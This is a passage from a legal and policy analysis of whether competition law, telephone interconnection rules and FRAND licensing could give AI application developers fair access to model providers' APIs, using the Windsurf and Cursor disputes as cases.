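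But Android Auto and WhatsApp give outside companies a way to reach users, whereas a model API supplies an input to their products. Enel had no equally convenient way to reach the screens of drivers who used Android Auto, but a coding tool can often replace one model with another. Noerr considers it unsettled whether the new test applies beyond digital platforms. A court that saw the API as an ordinary input could return to the Bronner test and require that access be indispensable. However, the Court relaxed that test largely because Google had chosen to open its system, and a provider that sells its model to the public has made the same choice.

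Capacity is another difference. Once Google had built a template for charging apps, admitting another app would have taken few extra resources, whereas each new deployer uses chips that the model provider could use for someone else. A real shortage should be a better justification than Meta's technical pressures, but the provider would still have to explain why it dropped one customer instead of reducing everyone's limits.

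The claim is much weaker for an unreleased model. If "the platform" means the API as a whole, a deployer could argue that each new model is part of a platform the provider has already opened. If it means each model separately, a model that runs only in the provider's own products looks more like Mediaprint's delivery service. The Court did not need to settle this because Android Auto was a single system, but the answer would decide whether a deployer could use the judgment to demand new releases.

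### Unequal terms in the EU

Some deployers have access but pay more or get worse service. Article 102 expressly covers a dominant company that applies "dissimilar conditions to equivalent transactions" and so puts some customers at a competitive disadvantage.

The leading case is MEO (2018). A Portuguese society that collects royalties for performers charged MEO, a television operator, more than it charged one of MEO's competitors. The Court of Justice held that a higher price is not automatically abusive. An authority must examine whether the difference could distort competition between the customers, considering its size, its duration and how much it adds to their costs. The authority does not have to prove that the customer actually lost business. The royalties were a small part of MEO's costs, and the society had no obvious reason to harm MEO because the two did not compete.

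The maker of a coding tool would have a better case than MEO if its model provider were dominant, because model use can be one of its largest costs and the provider may sell a competing tool. But this rule covers only differences in how a provider treats its customers, and the provider's own tool is not a customer.

Other parts of Article 102 partly fill that gap. In Google Shopping (2024), the Court of Justice upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google for displaying its own shopping service more prominently than its rivals'. The Court did not forbid every preference for a company's own products, so a deployer would still need evidence that the preference harmed competition by unfair means. Zapata Sevilla also points to Slovak Telekom (2021), where the Court held that the Commission does not have to prove indispensability when a supplier grants access on terms that harm competition.

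EU law is also more open than US law to complaints about a price squeeze. In TeliaSonera (2011), which concerned Swedish broadband, the Court held that a dominant supplier can abuse its position by leaving too small a gap between its wholesale and retail prices, even if rivals could manage without the wholesale product. The test is whether a rival as efficient as the supplier's own retail business could profit at those prices. The providers' flat-price coding subscriptions might fail it, depending on how much the average subscriber uses.

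### Zapata Sevilla's case for a strict standard

Zapata Sevilla accepts that Article 102 can apply to model providers but wants authorities to force access only in extreme cases. He argues that large technology companies create new markets while trying to enter each other's established ones. Microsoft, for example, used its investment in OpenAI to challenge Google's search business. If authorities were too quick to make successful providers share their models, the providers would have less reason to take such risks. He adds that a few successes have to pay for expensive failures such as Windows Phone, so high profits on one product do not prove that a company has earned enough from its investments.

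He recognises that the indispensability requirement may be too strict for digital markets, and proposes relaxing it and focusing on the provider's justification. Borrowing from Aspen Skiing, he would look for objective signs of intent, such as a company giving up short-term profit to damage a rival. A refusal would be abusive only if its sole plausible purpose were to exclude all competition.

He also reports two opposing views. Inge Graef argues that once switching costs and network effects protect a dominant company, authorities should favour competition between the businesses that depend on it. Thomas Höppner would require indispensability only when a supplier refuses a new customer, not when it ends existing supply. Höppner's distinction matters because model providers already sell access and may later withdraw it.

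The best reply to Zapata Sevilla is Android Auto, a later decision. The Court accepted that property rights and investment incentives can justify the strict Bronner test, but not for a platform its owner also built for outsiders to use. A provider that sells API access has already decided it can profit from serving deployers, and it can still charge them. Zapata Sevilla's intent test would also excuse nearly every refusal with mixed motives. In the Windsurf case, for example, Anthropic could point to scarce capacity even if rivalry with OpenAI mattered more.

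One part of his argument still holds. If opening an API subjects a company to a duty it would otherwise avoid, a future dominant provider has a reason to keep its best model for its own products. The Court's approach would then protect deployers that use existing models but make them less likely to get access to new ones.

### Digital regulation in the EU and the UK

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes fixed rules on "gatekeepers", very large companies that the Commission designates for particular services. The eligible services include search engines, app stores, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. Zapata Sevilla notes that general-purpose AI models are not on the list. A gatekeeper could therefore have obligations for its operating system but not for its model API.

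The Commission has nevertheless used the DMA for AI where a listed service was involved. In July 2026, it imposed binding measures on Google to give rival AI assistants a fair chance on Android, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. It used Article 102 against Meta instead because, as Steptoe explains, no DMA obligation properly fitted WhatsApp's business interface. When Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, announced the WhatsApp order, she said that keeping AI markets contestable was essential (Ribera 2026). But both decisions protect AI companies that need a platform to reach users, and neither gives a deployer a right to buy a model.

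The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to change cloud providers. A customer can leave on no more than two months' notice, the old provider must help with the move, and switching charges must end in January 2027. If a model API counts as a cloud service under the Act, which is plausible but unsettled, these rules would help a deployer switch providers. They do not stop a provider from ending the contract. Under a separate article, some clauses that one party imposes on the other are presumed unfair if they allow termination at unreasonably short notice, but that article covers terms about data and probably does not apply to the sale of model answers.

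The UK's ordinary prohibition on abuse of dominance closely resembles Article 102, but British courts do not have to follow Android Auto because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit. The UK also has a more flexible digital regime. A 2024 statute lets the Competition and Markets Authority designate a large company with entrenched power in a digital activity, which need not appear on a list. The authority can then forbid the company to discriminate between users or favour its own products. Its first designations, in October 2025, covered Google's search service and Apple's and Google's mobile platforms, but not the supply of models through an API.

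### Windsurf and Cursor

Both deployers would have trouble proving that their supplier was dominant, because they could offer their users other companies' models. A claimant could propose a narrower market, such as models good enough to run a coding agent, but several companies would still compete in it.

The table assumes that a court did find dominance and takes the remaining steps.

| Step | Windsurf | Cursor |
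|---|---|---|
| US: did the provider end voluntary dealing? | Yes for the withdrawn models; doubtful for Claude Sonnet 4 | Announced for existing models; no for Astra |
| US: was harming competition the only conceivable reason? | No: Anthropic was short of capacity | No: OpenAI cited breaches by Musk's companies |
| EU: had the provider opened the platform to outsiders? | Probably | Probably for existing models; doubtful for Astra |
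| EU: did the conduct hinder competition? | Arguable: some users left, but direct supply resumed after about six weeks | Weak: OpenAI never completed the cut-off |
| EU: did the provider have a justification? | Disputed: capacity, or a wish not to supply OpenAI | Disputed: OpenAI's distrust concerned the new owner |

A US claim would therefore fail even against a monopolist, unless the court abandoned the strict reading in Facebook. An EU claim would depend on evidence about the provider's reasons. Anthropic would have to show why a shortage required it to cut Windsurf's supply so sharply while it kept supplying others. OpenAI's contract let it leave after the takeover, but that does not excuse a dominant company from Article 102. OpenAI would need to show that SpaceX's ownership created a risk that a stricter contract could not control, and its new agreement with SpaceX in December suggests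 that a contract could.

Speed would also be a problem. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, while the Commission took almost eight months after Meta changed its policy to order access to WhatsApp. That was only the Commission's second interim measures order under the current rules, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. National authorities can move faster, and Italy's imposed interim measures on Meta before the Commission did.

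## How did telephone regulators make rivals' connections equal?

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress set rules in advance for how local telephone companies must treat their competitors, whereas competition authorities usually act after a dominant company has harmed a rival. Regulators then spent years working out how to measure "equal" treatment, using quantities such as the number of days a company took to install a line.

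### Local service before 1996

Until 1984, one company, AT&T, ran most of the American telephone system. It had more than 85% of local service, 85% of long-distance service and 82% of telephone equipment, according to *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* by Lawrence, who wrote it as policy director of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Lawrence explains that AT&T used its local networks, the hardest part for a competitor to copy, to keep rivals out of the long-distance and equipment markets. For example, it forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to its lines.

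AT&T settled a government antitrust case in 1982 by agreeing to give up its local networks, which passed to seven regional "Bell companies" in 1984. The settlement barred the Bell companies from most long-distance service, so they had less reason to discriminate between the long-distance companies that needed their lines. But each kept a near-monopoly on local calls in its region.

A new local telephone company had to run a wire to every customer, and those customers could call nobody outside its network unless the Bell company agreed to connect. Without that connection, a company with a thousand subscribers could offer calls to only those thousand people. The Bell company lost very little by refusing, because few of its own customers wanted to call them.

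Some states acted before Congress did. According to the FCC's *Application by Bell Atlantic New York for Authorization Under Section 271* (1999), New York let a rival sell dedicated business lines in 1985, required the Bell company to connect such rivals at its exchanges in 1989, and opened ordinary local service to competition in 1993. Many other states still protected the local monopoly by law.

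### The statutory duties

The oldest relevant rule is section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934, the source of the test for "like" service. It forbids a common carrier from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably in its charges, practices, facilities or services, and from giving anyone an undue preference. It protects a customer who buys what the carrier already sells, so it did little to help a company that wanted to use the carrier's local network to compete with the carrier.

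The 1996 Act placed heavier duties on the incumbents, the companies that already provided local service. Section 251(c)(2) requires an incumbent to connect its network to a rival's at any technically feasible point. The connection must be "at least equal in quality" to what the incumbent provides itself, so a rival can show a violation without finding another outside company that got a better deal.

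Section 251(c)(3) lets rivals lease parts of the incumbent's network, such as the wire between an exchange and a home. A rival could combine leased wires with its own switching equipment and avoid digging up the street. Unlike the right to interconnect, this right is limited by a test in which Congress told the FCC to consider whether lacking a part would "impair" the rival's ability to offer service. The FCC's first list had seven parts that every incumbent had to lease. As the Eighth Circuit's *Iowa Utilities Board v. FCC* (2000) recounts, the Supreme Court threw out the list in 1999 because the FCC had interpreted the impairment test too broadly.

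Congress avoided the need for an internal price by tying the incumbent's charges to cost, plus a reasonable profit if the state regulator allowed one. The FCC then told states to calculate what an efficient company would spend on the network with the best current technology, regardless of what the incumbent had installed. The Eighth Circuit called this the cost of "some imaginary carrier" and rejected the method, but the Supreme Court restored it in 2002.

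Section 252 of the U.S. Code's telecommunications title governs contracts between the incumbent and its rivals. If the two companies cannot agree, either can request arbitration from the state regulator between the 135th and 160th day after the rival asks to negotiate. The regulator must decide within nine months of the rival's request. It may reject a negotiated contract that discriminates against a carrier that is not a party to it. Once it approves a contract, it must make the text available for public inspection within ten days. Under section 252(i), the incumbent must offer the same service "upon the same terms and conditions" to any other carrier that asks.

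This last rule lets a small company benefit from a large one's bargaining power. The small company doesn't have to show that it is similarly situated to the first customer. Under the FCC's rules, the incumbent has to prove that serving the small company would cost more or would not be technically feasible. At first, the FCC let rivals pick favourable clauses out of several contracts. This made incumbents reluctant to trade concessions, because a third company could take a concession without giving anything in return. In 2004, the FCC began requiring rivals to adopt a whole contract or none of it.

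### Equal, but not better

The FCC's 1996 rules also went beyond equality by requiring an incumbent to supply, on request, connections and leased network parts of higher quality than it used itself. The Eighth Circuit struck those rules down in 1997 and again in 2000. It held that the FCC could not change the statute's "at least equal in quality" to "superior in quality", because the statute sets equal quality as the minimum and requires nothing more. The Eighth Circuit's *Iowa Utilities Board v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002) withdrew other parts of the 2000 ruling on the Supreme Court's instructions but left this part in place.

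A rival could therefore demand nothing better than the incumbent's own standards. If a company wanted to sell hospitals faster repairs than the incumbent offered, it could request them, but the incumbent could refuse. An incumbent that served its own customers poorly could also give its rivals' customers equally poor service. Under the same rule, a model provider would not have to guarantee a deployer a response time that it did not guarantee its own application.

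The Iowa Administrative Code's *Interconnection requirements* (2025) still requires a local utility to give others a connection equal in quality to its own, although the FCC has ended many of the leasing duties as cable and mobile networks spread.

### Long distance as the reward

Bell companies had little reason to help their rivals, so Congress gave them an incentive. Under section 271 of the Act, a Bell company could sell long-distance service to customers in its own region once it had opened its local network there to rivals. It had to satisfy a 14-item checklist that included interconnection, leased wires, access to emergency calls and the right of customers to keep their numbers when they switched. The company applied state by state, and the FCC decided each application.

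The FCC turned down several applications before it approved Bell Atlantic's for New York in December 1999. It used two standards. For tasks Bell Atlantic also did for its own customers, such as installing a line, it had to give rivals service "at parity" with those customers. For other tasks, its performance had to give an efficient competitor "a meaningful opportunity to compete".

Bell Atlantic never had to move a working line to a rival for itself, so the FCC could not directly compare its service to rivals with its service to itself. Technicians had to disconnect the wire from Bell Atlantic's switch and attach it to the rival's without cutting the customer off for long. The FCC accepted evidence that Bell Atlantic completed at least 90% of these moves within the agreed time, that no more than 5% disrupted service, and that fewer than 2% of the lines led to reports of installation trouble.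 New lines did allow a direct comparison, and there Bell Atlantic missed fewer appointments with its rivals' customers than with its own.

Regulators used outside tests as well as Bell Atlantic's own figures. The accounting firm KPMG posed as a new telephone company, and Hewlett-Packard built the software that connected it to Bell Atlantic's ordering systems. They placed test orders, found many faults and tested again after Bell Atlantic fixed them. State officials also checked every month that Bell Atlantic was calculating its results as the rules required. The New York review took two and a half years.

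The Justice Department was less satisfied than the FCC. It still saw serious problems with the ordering systems and leased wires, and advised the FCC to refuse the application or attach strict conditions. The FCC approved it anyway, partly because New York had set up financial penalties for future poor service. Within three months, Bell Atlantic had to settle an FCC investigation into its handling of rivals' electronic orders, some of which it had lost. The same failures led to the Trinko lawsuit. Bell Atlantic, which soon became Verizon, paid $3 million to the US Treasury and owed its rivals $10 million under New York's orders. The FCC also required new reports on that specific failure, which suggests that the measures it had praised in December were not enough.

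By the end of 2003, the Bell companies had permission to sell long distance in every state they served. The FCC could in theory suspend a permission, but it had no more permissions to offer in return for good service to rivals, so that service now depended mainly on the penalties.

### Measures and automatic payments

The Act did not mention performance measures or automatic penalties. According to the Brattle Group (2003), an economic consultancy, they came largely from negotiations between the Bell companies and regulators, and most states had them by 2003. New York adopted its plan seven weeks before the FCC's approval, and Massachusetts's telephone regulator, the DTE, adopted New York's measures in January 2000. Verizon (2006) was still using a New York plan that credited money to rivals' bills. The plan scored measures that allowed a direct comparison separately from those that did not.

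California's regulator first defined what to measure, such as the time taken to install a line or correct a fault. It then chose a statistical test to decide whether a rival had received worse service, and finally set the payment for failing it. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Opinion on the Performance Incentives Plan for Pacific Bell Telephone Company* (2002) calls the plan "self-executing" because Pacific Bell owed money whenever its monthly figures failed the test, without any complaint or hearing. The payments rose as performance got worse, and went partly to the affected rivals and partly to telephone customers in general.

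The California Public Utilities Commission limited Pacific Bell's payments to $15 million a month, or $180 million a year. The annual limit was about 12% of the $1.5 billion the company earned from local service in 2000. It protected Pacific Bell from ruin if a measure was badly designed, but it also let the company calculate the most that discrimination could cost it under the plan.

Each side proposed a scheme for penalty payments, and on the same data the payments differed by millions of dollars a month. The companies treated performance data as confidential, so only Pacific Bell and Verizon had enough of it to calculate what each scheme would have cost. Their rivals had to rely on those calculations when arguing about penalties.

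### The modified z-test

Installation times vary, so a rival with only a few dozen orders may have a longer average wait than the incumbent's customers by chance, without any discrimination. The California Public Utilities Commission compared a rival's orders to a sample drawn from all the incumbent's work. If many samples of the same size from the incumbent's own customers had average waits just as long, the rival's result is not evidence of worse treatment.

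Regulators in New York, Texas and California measured this with the modified z-test:

z = (rival mean − own mean) / (own standard deviation × √(1/n_own + 1/n_rival))

The numerator is the gap between the two averages. The standard deviation measures how much the incumbent's own installation times vary around their average, and the two n's are the numbers of orders. The denominator is the gap that chance would typically produce if the incumbent treated everyone alike.

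Suppose an incumbent completes 10,000 orders for its own customers in an average of 5.0 days, with a standard deviation of 3 days, and 100 orders for a rival in an average of 5.6 days. The gap is 0.6 days and its standard error is 3 × √(1/10,000 + 1/100), or about 0.30 days. Dividing the gap by the standard error gives a z of about 1.99. Under equal treatment, a z at least this high would occur about 2.3% of the time. California treated any result with a probability below 10% as a failure, so the incumbent would have to pay.

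An ordinary z-test would also use the spread of the rival's installation times, which would let the incumbent hide discrimination by serving the rival erratically. If it completed some orders at once and others very late, the rival's standard deviation would grow, the gap expected by chance would grow with it, and z would fall. In the example, if the rival's times had a standard deviation of 6 days, a test that used each group's own standard deviation would produce a z of only about 1.0, and the incumbent would pass. The modified test leaves out the rival's spread, so the incumbent can't lower z this way.

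Some variations on the example show that the test still has weaknesses. In each, the incumbent's own average stays at 5 days and its standard deviation at 3 days.

| Own orders | Rival's orders | Rival's average | z | Chance of such a result under equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.6 days | 1.99 | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5.6 days | 0.63 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 100 (90 take 4 days, 10 take 14 days) | 5.0 days | 0 | 50% |
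| 179,000 | 179,000 | 5.02 days | 1.99 | 2.3% |

In the second row, a small rival suffers the same delay as the larger one but cannot prove it. In the third, one customer in ten waits two weeks, which could ruin a new company's reputation, but the test detects nothing because the averages match. *A Single, Powerful, Nonparametric Statistic for Continuous-data Telecommunications Parity Testing* (2005) cites earlier work by Opdyke showing that companies could manipulate the modified test, and that in many realistic conditions it had no power to detect inferior service. In the last row, with as many orders as the largest data sets California examined, a half-hour delay counts as a failure even though no customer would notice it. A regulator with that much data also needs a rule for how large a difference must be to matter.

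Regulators also had to weigh the risk of missing real discrimination against the risk of punishing an innocent company. Pacific Bell wanted to count only results with a probability below 5% under equal treatment, while California set the threshold at 10%. If the true delay in the example were 0.6 days, Pacific Bell's threshold would catch it in just under two-thirds of months and California's in about three-quarters. But under California's threshold, an incumbent that treats everyone equally fails about one test in ten. Pacific Bell therefore asked the regulator to forgive the number of failures that chance could explain. It was failing fewer tests than that at the time, so under its proposal it would have paid nothing for a typical month's results.

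For small samples, Verizon proposed a permutation test. A computer pools the incumbent's and the rival's orders, randomly reassigns them many times to groups of the original sizes, and counts how often the rival's group does at least as badly as it actually did. The test doesn't assume that averages follow a bell curve, which is an unsafe assumption when most orders are quick and a few are very slow. But the commission worried that the test might give too little weight to the worst cases. In one example it examined, doubling a rival's longest delay from 5 to 10 raised z from 1.2 to 3.0 but didn't change the permutation result.

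### BT's shared systems

Britain tried to remove the opportunity for unequal treatment instead of measuring its results. BT, the former state monopoly, owned nearly all the telephone wires into British homes and also sold telephone and broadband service over them. In 2005, the regulator, Ofcom, was considering referring the market to the Competition Commission, which could have ordered a break-up. BT avoided a referral by giving Ofcom legally binding undertakings, and in January 2006 it moved its local network into a separate division called Openreach.

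The central promise was "equivalence of inputs", which meant that Openreach had to sell the same products to BT's retail businesses and their rivals, at the same prices, on the same timescales, and through the same systems and processes. An American incumbent could run one ordering system for itself and another for its rivals, as long as the outcomes were similar. Under equivalence of inputs, a fault in Openreach's ordering system would also stop BT's own sales staff, so BT would want it fixed.

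The undertakings also required BT to tie Openreach managers' bonuses to Openreach's results rather than the wider group's, and to keep rivals' confidential information away from BT's retail staff. A board with a majority of independent members monitored compliance. Complying was expensive because BT had to build new systems and move millions of customers onto them over several years. For some older products, Ofcom let BT and its rivals use separate systems if the results were comparable.

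Some disputes continued despite the shared systems. In 2017, Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had misused its contracts to reduce the compensation it owed other companies for delivering business lines late. Equivalence of inputs had also worked much better for selling existing products than for choosing new ones, and Ofcom had concluded that BT could still favour its retail businesses when deciding where and how to invest in the network. BT agreed in 2017 to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own board, though BT still owns it.

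### Net neutrality

Net neutrality applied equal treatment to broadband, but it protected websites and applications that often had no contract with the broadband company. The FCC's 2015 rules barred broadband companies from blocking lawful content, selectively slowing it down, or giving some traffic priority in return for payment. The companies did not have to lease their networks to competitors.

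The bans on blocking and slowing traffic had an exception for "reasonable network management". A company could block or slow traffic if its main purpose was technical, not commercial, and it tailored the measure to that purpose.

An earlier dispute over the cable company Comcast shows how such an exception works. In 2007, users discovered that Comcast was interfering with BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files that people also used to watch video. Comcast said it was managing congestion. The FCC found in 2008 that the company interfered even when its network was not congested, and that it targeted people who used little capacity while leaving heavy users of other applications alone. The D.C. Circuit overturned the FCC's order in 2010 for lack of legal authority, but by then Comcast had switched to slowing the heaviest users in congested areas, whatever application they were using. A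 regulator could similarly check whether a model provider that is short of chips limits service only when capacity is short, and whether it limits customers based on how much they use rather than what they use it for.

The United States has no federal net neutrality rule today. The FCC repealed the 2015 rules in 2017 and restored similar ones in 2024. In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck those down because it held that broadband is an "information service" under the Communications Act, and the FCC may not impose common-carrier duties on such services. The Supreme Court had ruled a few months earlier that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the court gave little weight to the FCC's view of broadband. California and a few other states have their own net neutrality laws, and California's has survived the industry's attempts to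 block it in court.

The rules were fragile because the FCC had derived them from a statute that never mentioned broadband neutrality, so each new majority at the agency could read the statute differently. The interconnection duties lasted longer because Congress had written them into law. An agency that tried to create a duty for model providers out of existing telephone law would probably lose for the same reason the FCC did.

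### What carries over to models

Two telephone companies had to connect because their customers wanted to call each other. A programmer who uses an independent coding tool doesn't need to reach Claude Code's users, so a deployer is more like a company leasing wires under section 251(c)(3). Congress made the right to lease depend on whether the rival would be impaired without it. A deployer that can choose among several comparable models would have trouble meeting this condition today. But the duty could begin to apply if one provider's model moved so far ahead that deployers could not compete without it.

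Telephone service was also standardised. An installed line did the same job for every customer, and a day's delay in installing it meant the same thing everywhere. A deployer's response times, error rates and uptime can similarly be compared with those of the provider's own application. The quality of a model's answers has no agreed unit, so a parity test for it is much harder to design.

A bigger difference is that foundation models change much faster than telephone networks. Lawrence notes that telecommunications networks get a major upgrade once or twice a decade, while OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years. Providers now release new models every month or so. A nine-month arbitration would not have helped Windsurf, which regained direct access to Claude in about six weeks, and a review as long as New York's would outlast several generations of models.

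Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that AI does not move too fast to regulate. The supply chain of chips, cloud computing, models and applications is fairly stable, they argue, even though the products keep improving, and waiting gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves. This is a good reply to the objection that a duty would be obsolete as soon as Congress passed it, since the relationship between provider and deployer has changed much less than the models have. But it does not help a regulator who has to specify, in detail and in advance, what equal service from next month's model would be.

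The telephone rules that did not depend on a description of the product would therefore transfer best. One is contract adoption. If it applied to models, a startup could ask OpenAI for the terms it gave SpaceX in December 2026. Under the all-or-nothing version, the startup would also have to accept the contract's restrictions on how it used the models, and it might not be able to afford the controls they required. Another is BT's approach, under which a provider could be required to run its own coding tool through the API it sells to others, with the same model versions on the same day. That would address delayed releases without a new set of measures for each model. It would not cover the provider's decision to train a model on its own tool, just as BT's undertakings did not settle where Openreach should invest.

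Telephone and broadband companies carry other people's words, whereas a model produces the answer itself. Lawrence calls telephone networks "passive pipes" for this reason. A broadband company can comply with net neutrality by ignoring the content of its traffic, but a model provider that ignored the content of requests would have to help people it now refuses. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) draws on the 1996 Act to propose fair and nondiscriminatory access to models, subject to national security and safety protections. It says access must come first because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. But equal access need not come first, because a government could require a provider to let safety inspectors test a model without requiring it to sell the model to competitors on equal terms.

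The reward for cooperating would be the hardest part to reproduce. The Bell companies cooperated because the law kept them out of the long-distance business until they did, but model providers already sell applications to anyone who wants them. Unless a legislature first restricted that business, a regulator would have to rely on penalties larger than what a provider could gain by holding back a rival.

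## What does "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" mean for access to a model?

Congress required telephone companies to offer equal terms, whereas owners of mobile-phone patents accept that duty by promising to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Courts have disagreed about what "non-discriminatory" adds to that promise. On one reading, a start-up could claim the discount that a model provider gives its largest customer, but on another it would have to pay the ordinary price as long as that price was fair.

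### Why patent owners make the promise

Phones from different manufacturers have to work on the same networks, so the industry agrees on technical standards such as 4G. A patent is essential to a standard if nobody can build a compliant phone without using the patented invention. The main 4G standard, LTE, has more than 4,700 essential patents, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd v ZTE Corp. and ZTE Deutschland GmbH* (2015).

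While engineers are designing a standard, they can choose between competing inventions, which limits what any one owner can charge. Once manufacturers have built phones around the chosen invention, the alternatives may disappear. The owner could then threaten to block sales of the phones and demand far more than the invention was worth before the choice, a tactic lawyers call "hold-up".

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) tries to prevent hold-up by asking patent owners early for an irrevocable promise to license on FRAND terms. The UK Supreme Court's *Unwired Planet International Ltd v Huawei Technologies (UK) Co Ltd* (2020) describes the procedure. An owner has three months to make the promise. If it refuses, ETSI can look for another technology or stop work on that part of the standard. Most owners have a good reason to agree, because a place in the standard guarantees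 demand for their invention. Once an owner has promised, any manufacturer can enforce the promise. ETSI's policy also aims to protect owners from "holding out", in which a manufacturer uses the invention without paying and drags out negotiations.

Ericsson's history with LTE shows why it matters whether a rate is set before or after a technology is adopted. In 2008, when LTE was competing with a technology called WiMAX, Ericsson said that all the essential LTE patents together should cost phone makers 6–8% of a handset's price. It expected to own 20–25% of those patents, so it put its own fair rate at about 1.5%. LTE won, and WiMAX became obsolete. The Chinese phone maker TCL later challenged Ericsson's licence offers in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2018). The court treated the 2008 statements as a pledge to the market. It said that raising the rate after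 adoption, without adding anything to the standard, was "the definition of hold-up".

### The best rate or a fair rate?

Unwired Planet bought essential patents from Ericsson and made its money by licensing them. In July 2016, it gave Samsung a worldwide licence at a very low rate. Unwired was in financial trouble, and its new owner wanted to build a relationship with Samsung. Huawei demanded an equally low rate.

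Huawei relied on a strict reading, which the trial judge called "hard-edged", that a patent owner must offer similar terms to all similarly situated licensees unless it has an objective reason to treat them differently. This would have let Huawei claim the best deal given to any similar company. The courts agreed that Huawei and Samsung were similarly situated, so the outcome depended on which reading was right.

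The UK Supreme Court rejected the strict reading. It treated "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" as a single obligation to offer everyone a fair market price, which must reflect the value of the patents and must not depend on who the licensee is. The court described this as "a single royalty price list available to all". A patent owner that makes such an offer may still give one company a better deal without extending it to the others.

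The court's strongest evidence came from ETSI's records. A 1993 draft of the policy contained a "most-favourable licence" clause, which would have let a licensee swap its terms for better ones given to another company in comparable circumstances. ETSI dropped the clause in 1994, and the court refused to read it back into the word "non-discriminatory". The court also reasoned that an owner may offer its first licensee a low rate to attract others, or sell a cheap licence to survive a crisis. If every competitor could claim the same rate, the first company would gain no advantage by accepting, and the owner would have permanently devalued its patents.

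These commercial reasons apply to model providers too. A provider might, for example, give an early customer a discount in return for publicity. But ETSI's drafting history is irrelevant to a new law about models, and a legislature could choose the strict reading. A court would then mainly have to compare contracts, whereas the UK Supreme Court's reading would also require it to decide what a fair price would be.

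### Which companies are similar?

Ericsson wanted the court to compare TCL with phone makers in the middle and lower parts of the market, while TCL wanted to include Apple and Samsung. Ericsson's economist would have compared TCL only with companies that had similar market strategies, and TCL's economist would have compared it with every company that used the same technology.

The court compared TCL with companies that were reasonably well established in the world market. TCL was the seventh-largest phone maker by volume in 2015, and the court found it similar to Apple, Samsung, Huawei, LG, HTC and ZTE. It excluded Karbonn and Coolpad because each sold mostly in one country. The court treated brand recognition, profitability and retail stores as irrelevant because they had nothing to do with Ericsson's patents. It used sales volume to filter out small and niche companies, but held that volume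 alone did not justify charging similar companies different rates. Otherwise, the largest companies could always claim to be in a category of their own. Cleary Gottlieb's *TCL v. Ericsson* (2018) notes that the ruling did not require identical rates for everyone, but did require Ericsson to justify the differences.

The ruling no longer has legal force, but the judge's reasoning remains useful as a detailed attempt to define similar customers. Comparative Patent Remedies' *Federal Circuit Reverses TCL v. Ericsson Judgment on Jury Trial Grounds* (2019) explains that the appeal court overturned the ruling because the trial judge alone had decided part of the payment, on which Ericsson had a right to a jury. The court did not reject the FRAND analysis on its merits. It also vacated the finding that Ericsson's offers were not FRAND, according to IPWatchdog (2019).

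Courts also disagree about whether a disadvantaged licensee must prove harm to competition. The trial judge in Unwired Planet would have required such proof even under the strict reading. The TCL court rejected that requirement, and the UK Supreme Court did not need to decide the question.

### How must the parties negotiate?

Huawei sued ZTE in Germany over an essential LTE patent. ZTE was selling products that used the invention and had not paid for it, although the two companies had discussed a licence. The German court asked when a dominant patent owner that has promised FRAND terms may seek an injunction, which would stop those sales. The Court of Justice set out these steps:

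1. The owner tells the manufacturer which patent it is using and how.
2. The manufacturer says it is willing to take a FRAND licence.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer, including the royalty and how it calculated it.
4. The manufacturer responds diligently and in good faith. If it rejects the offer, it must promptly make a FRAND counter-offer in writing.
5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, a manufacturer that is already using the invention provides security, such as a bank guarantee.

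If they still disagree, both may ask an independent third party to set the royalty. The manufacturer may keep challenging the patent's validity while it negotiates. If the manufacturer fails to respond properly, an owner that has followed its part of the procedure can seek an injunction without abusing its dominant position.

The owner has to make the first detailed offer partly because it knows what its other licensees pay. The court noted that when those contracts are secret, the owner is better placed to check that its offer is non-discriminatory. Like a prospective licensee, a deployer negotiating with a model provider doesn't know what others pay.

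But a deployer has less bargaining power than ZTE did. ZTE already had the invention in its products, so Huawei needed a court to stop it, whereas a model provider can close a deployer's account without one. To protect a deployer, a similar procedure would have to keep the API open during the dispute. For example, the deployer could pay the undisputed part of the price to the provider and deposit the rest with a third party.

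### From patents to platforms and data

EU law used FRAND terms well beyond patents before it regulated digital platforms. Heim and Nikolic (2019), in *A FRAND Regime for Dominant Digital Platforms*, list rules on chemicals, telecommunications, payment services, vehicle emissions and financial benchmarks, among others. The European Commission also required Microsoft to share technical information about its operating system on FRAND terms. Heim and Nikolic, whose paper had support from the intellectual-property research group 4iP Council, see FRAND as a way for authorities to secure access without setting the exact price.

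Article 6(12) of the Digital Markets Act applies this approach to the largest app stores, search engines and social networks. Their owners must publish FRAND conditions of access for business users, including a way to settle disputes, and the Commission assesses whether the conditions comply. When the Commission specifies what a company must do, it must check that no imbalance of rights and obligations remains and that the company does not gain a disproportionate advantage (EUR-Lex, 2022). The Act's preamble suggests comparing the company's prices with those of similar platforms, with its own prices in other regions, and with the terms on which it provides the same service to itself. The last comparison goes further than Unwired Planet or TCL, which only compared outside licensees. According to the preamble, however, the obligation does not create a right of access.

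Article 6(12) does not currently cover a model API. The Commission could extend it to other services on the Act's list, such as cloud computing, if a market investigation showed a need. One ground for extending it is that rivals lack the same access to "a key input" as the gatekeeper. A deployer could benefit if the Commission extended the obligation to cloud services, designated the provider's service, and treated the model API as part of that service.

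The EU's Data Act has more detailed FRAND rules. If a farmer asks a tractor manufacturer to send the tractor's data to an independent repair company, the manufacturer must share it on FRAND terms and may not discriminate between comparable recipients, including companies it is linked to. If the repair company complains of discrimination and gives reasons, the manufacturer must promptly provide information showing that there was none. This partly solves the problem of secret contracts, because the company that holds the information has to justify its terms.

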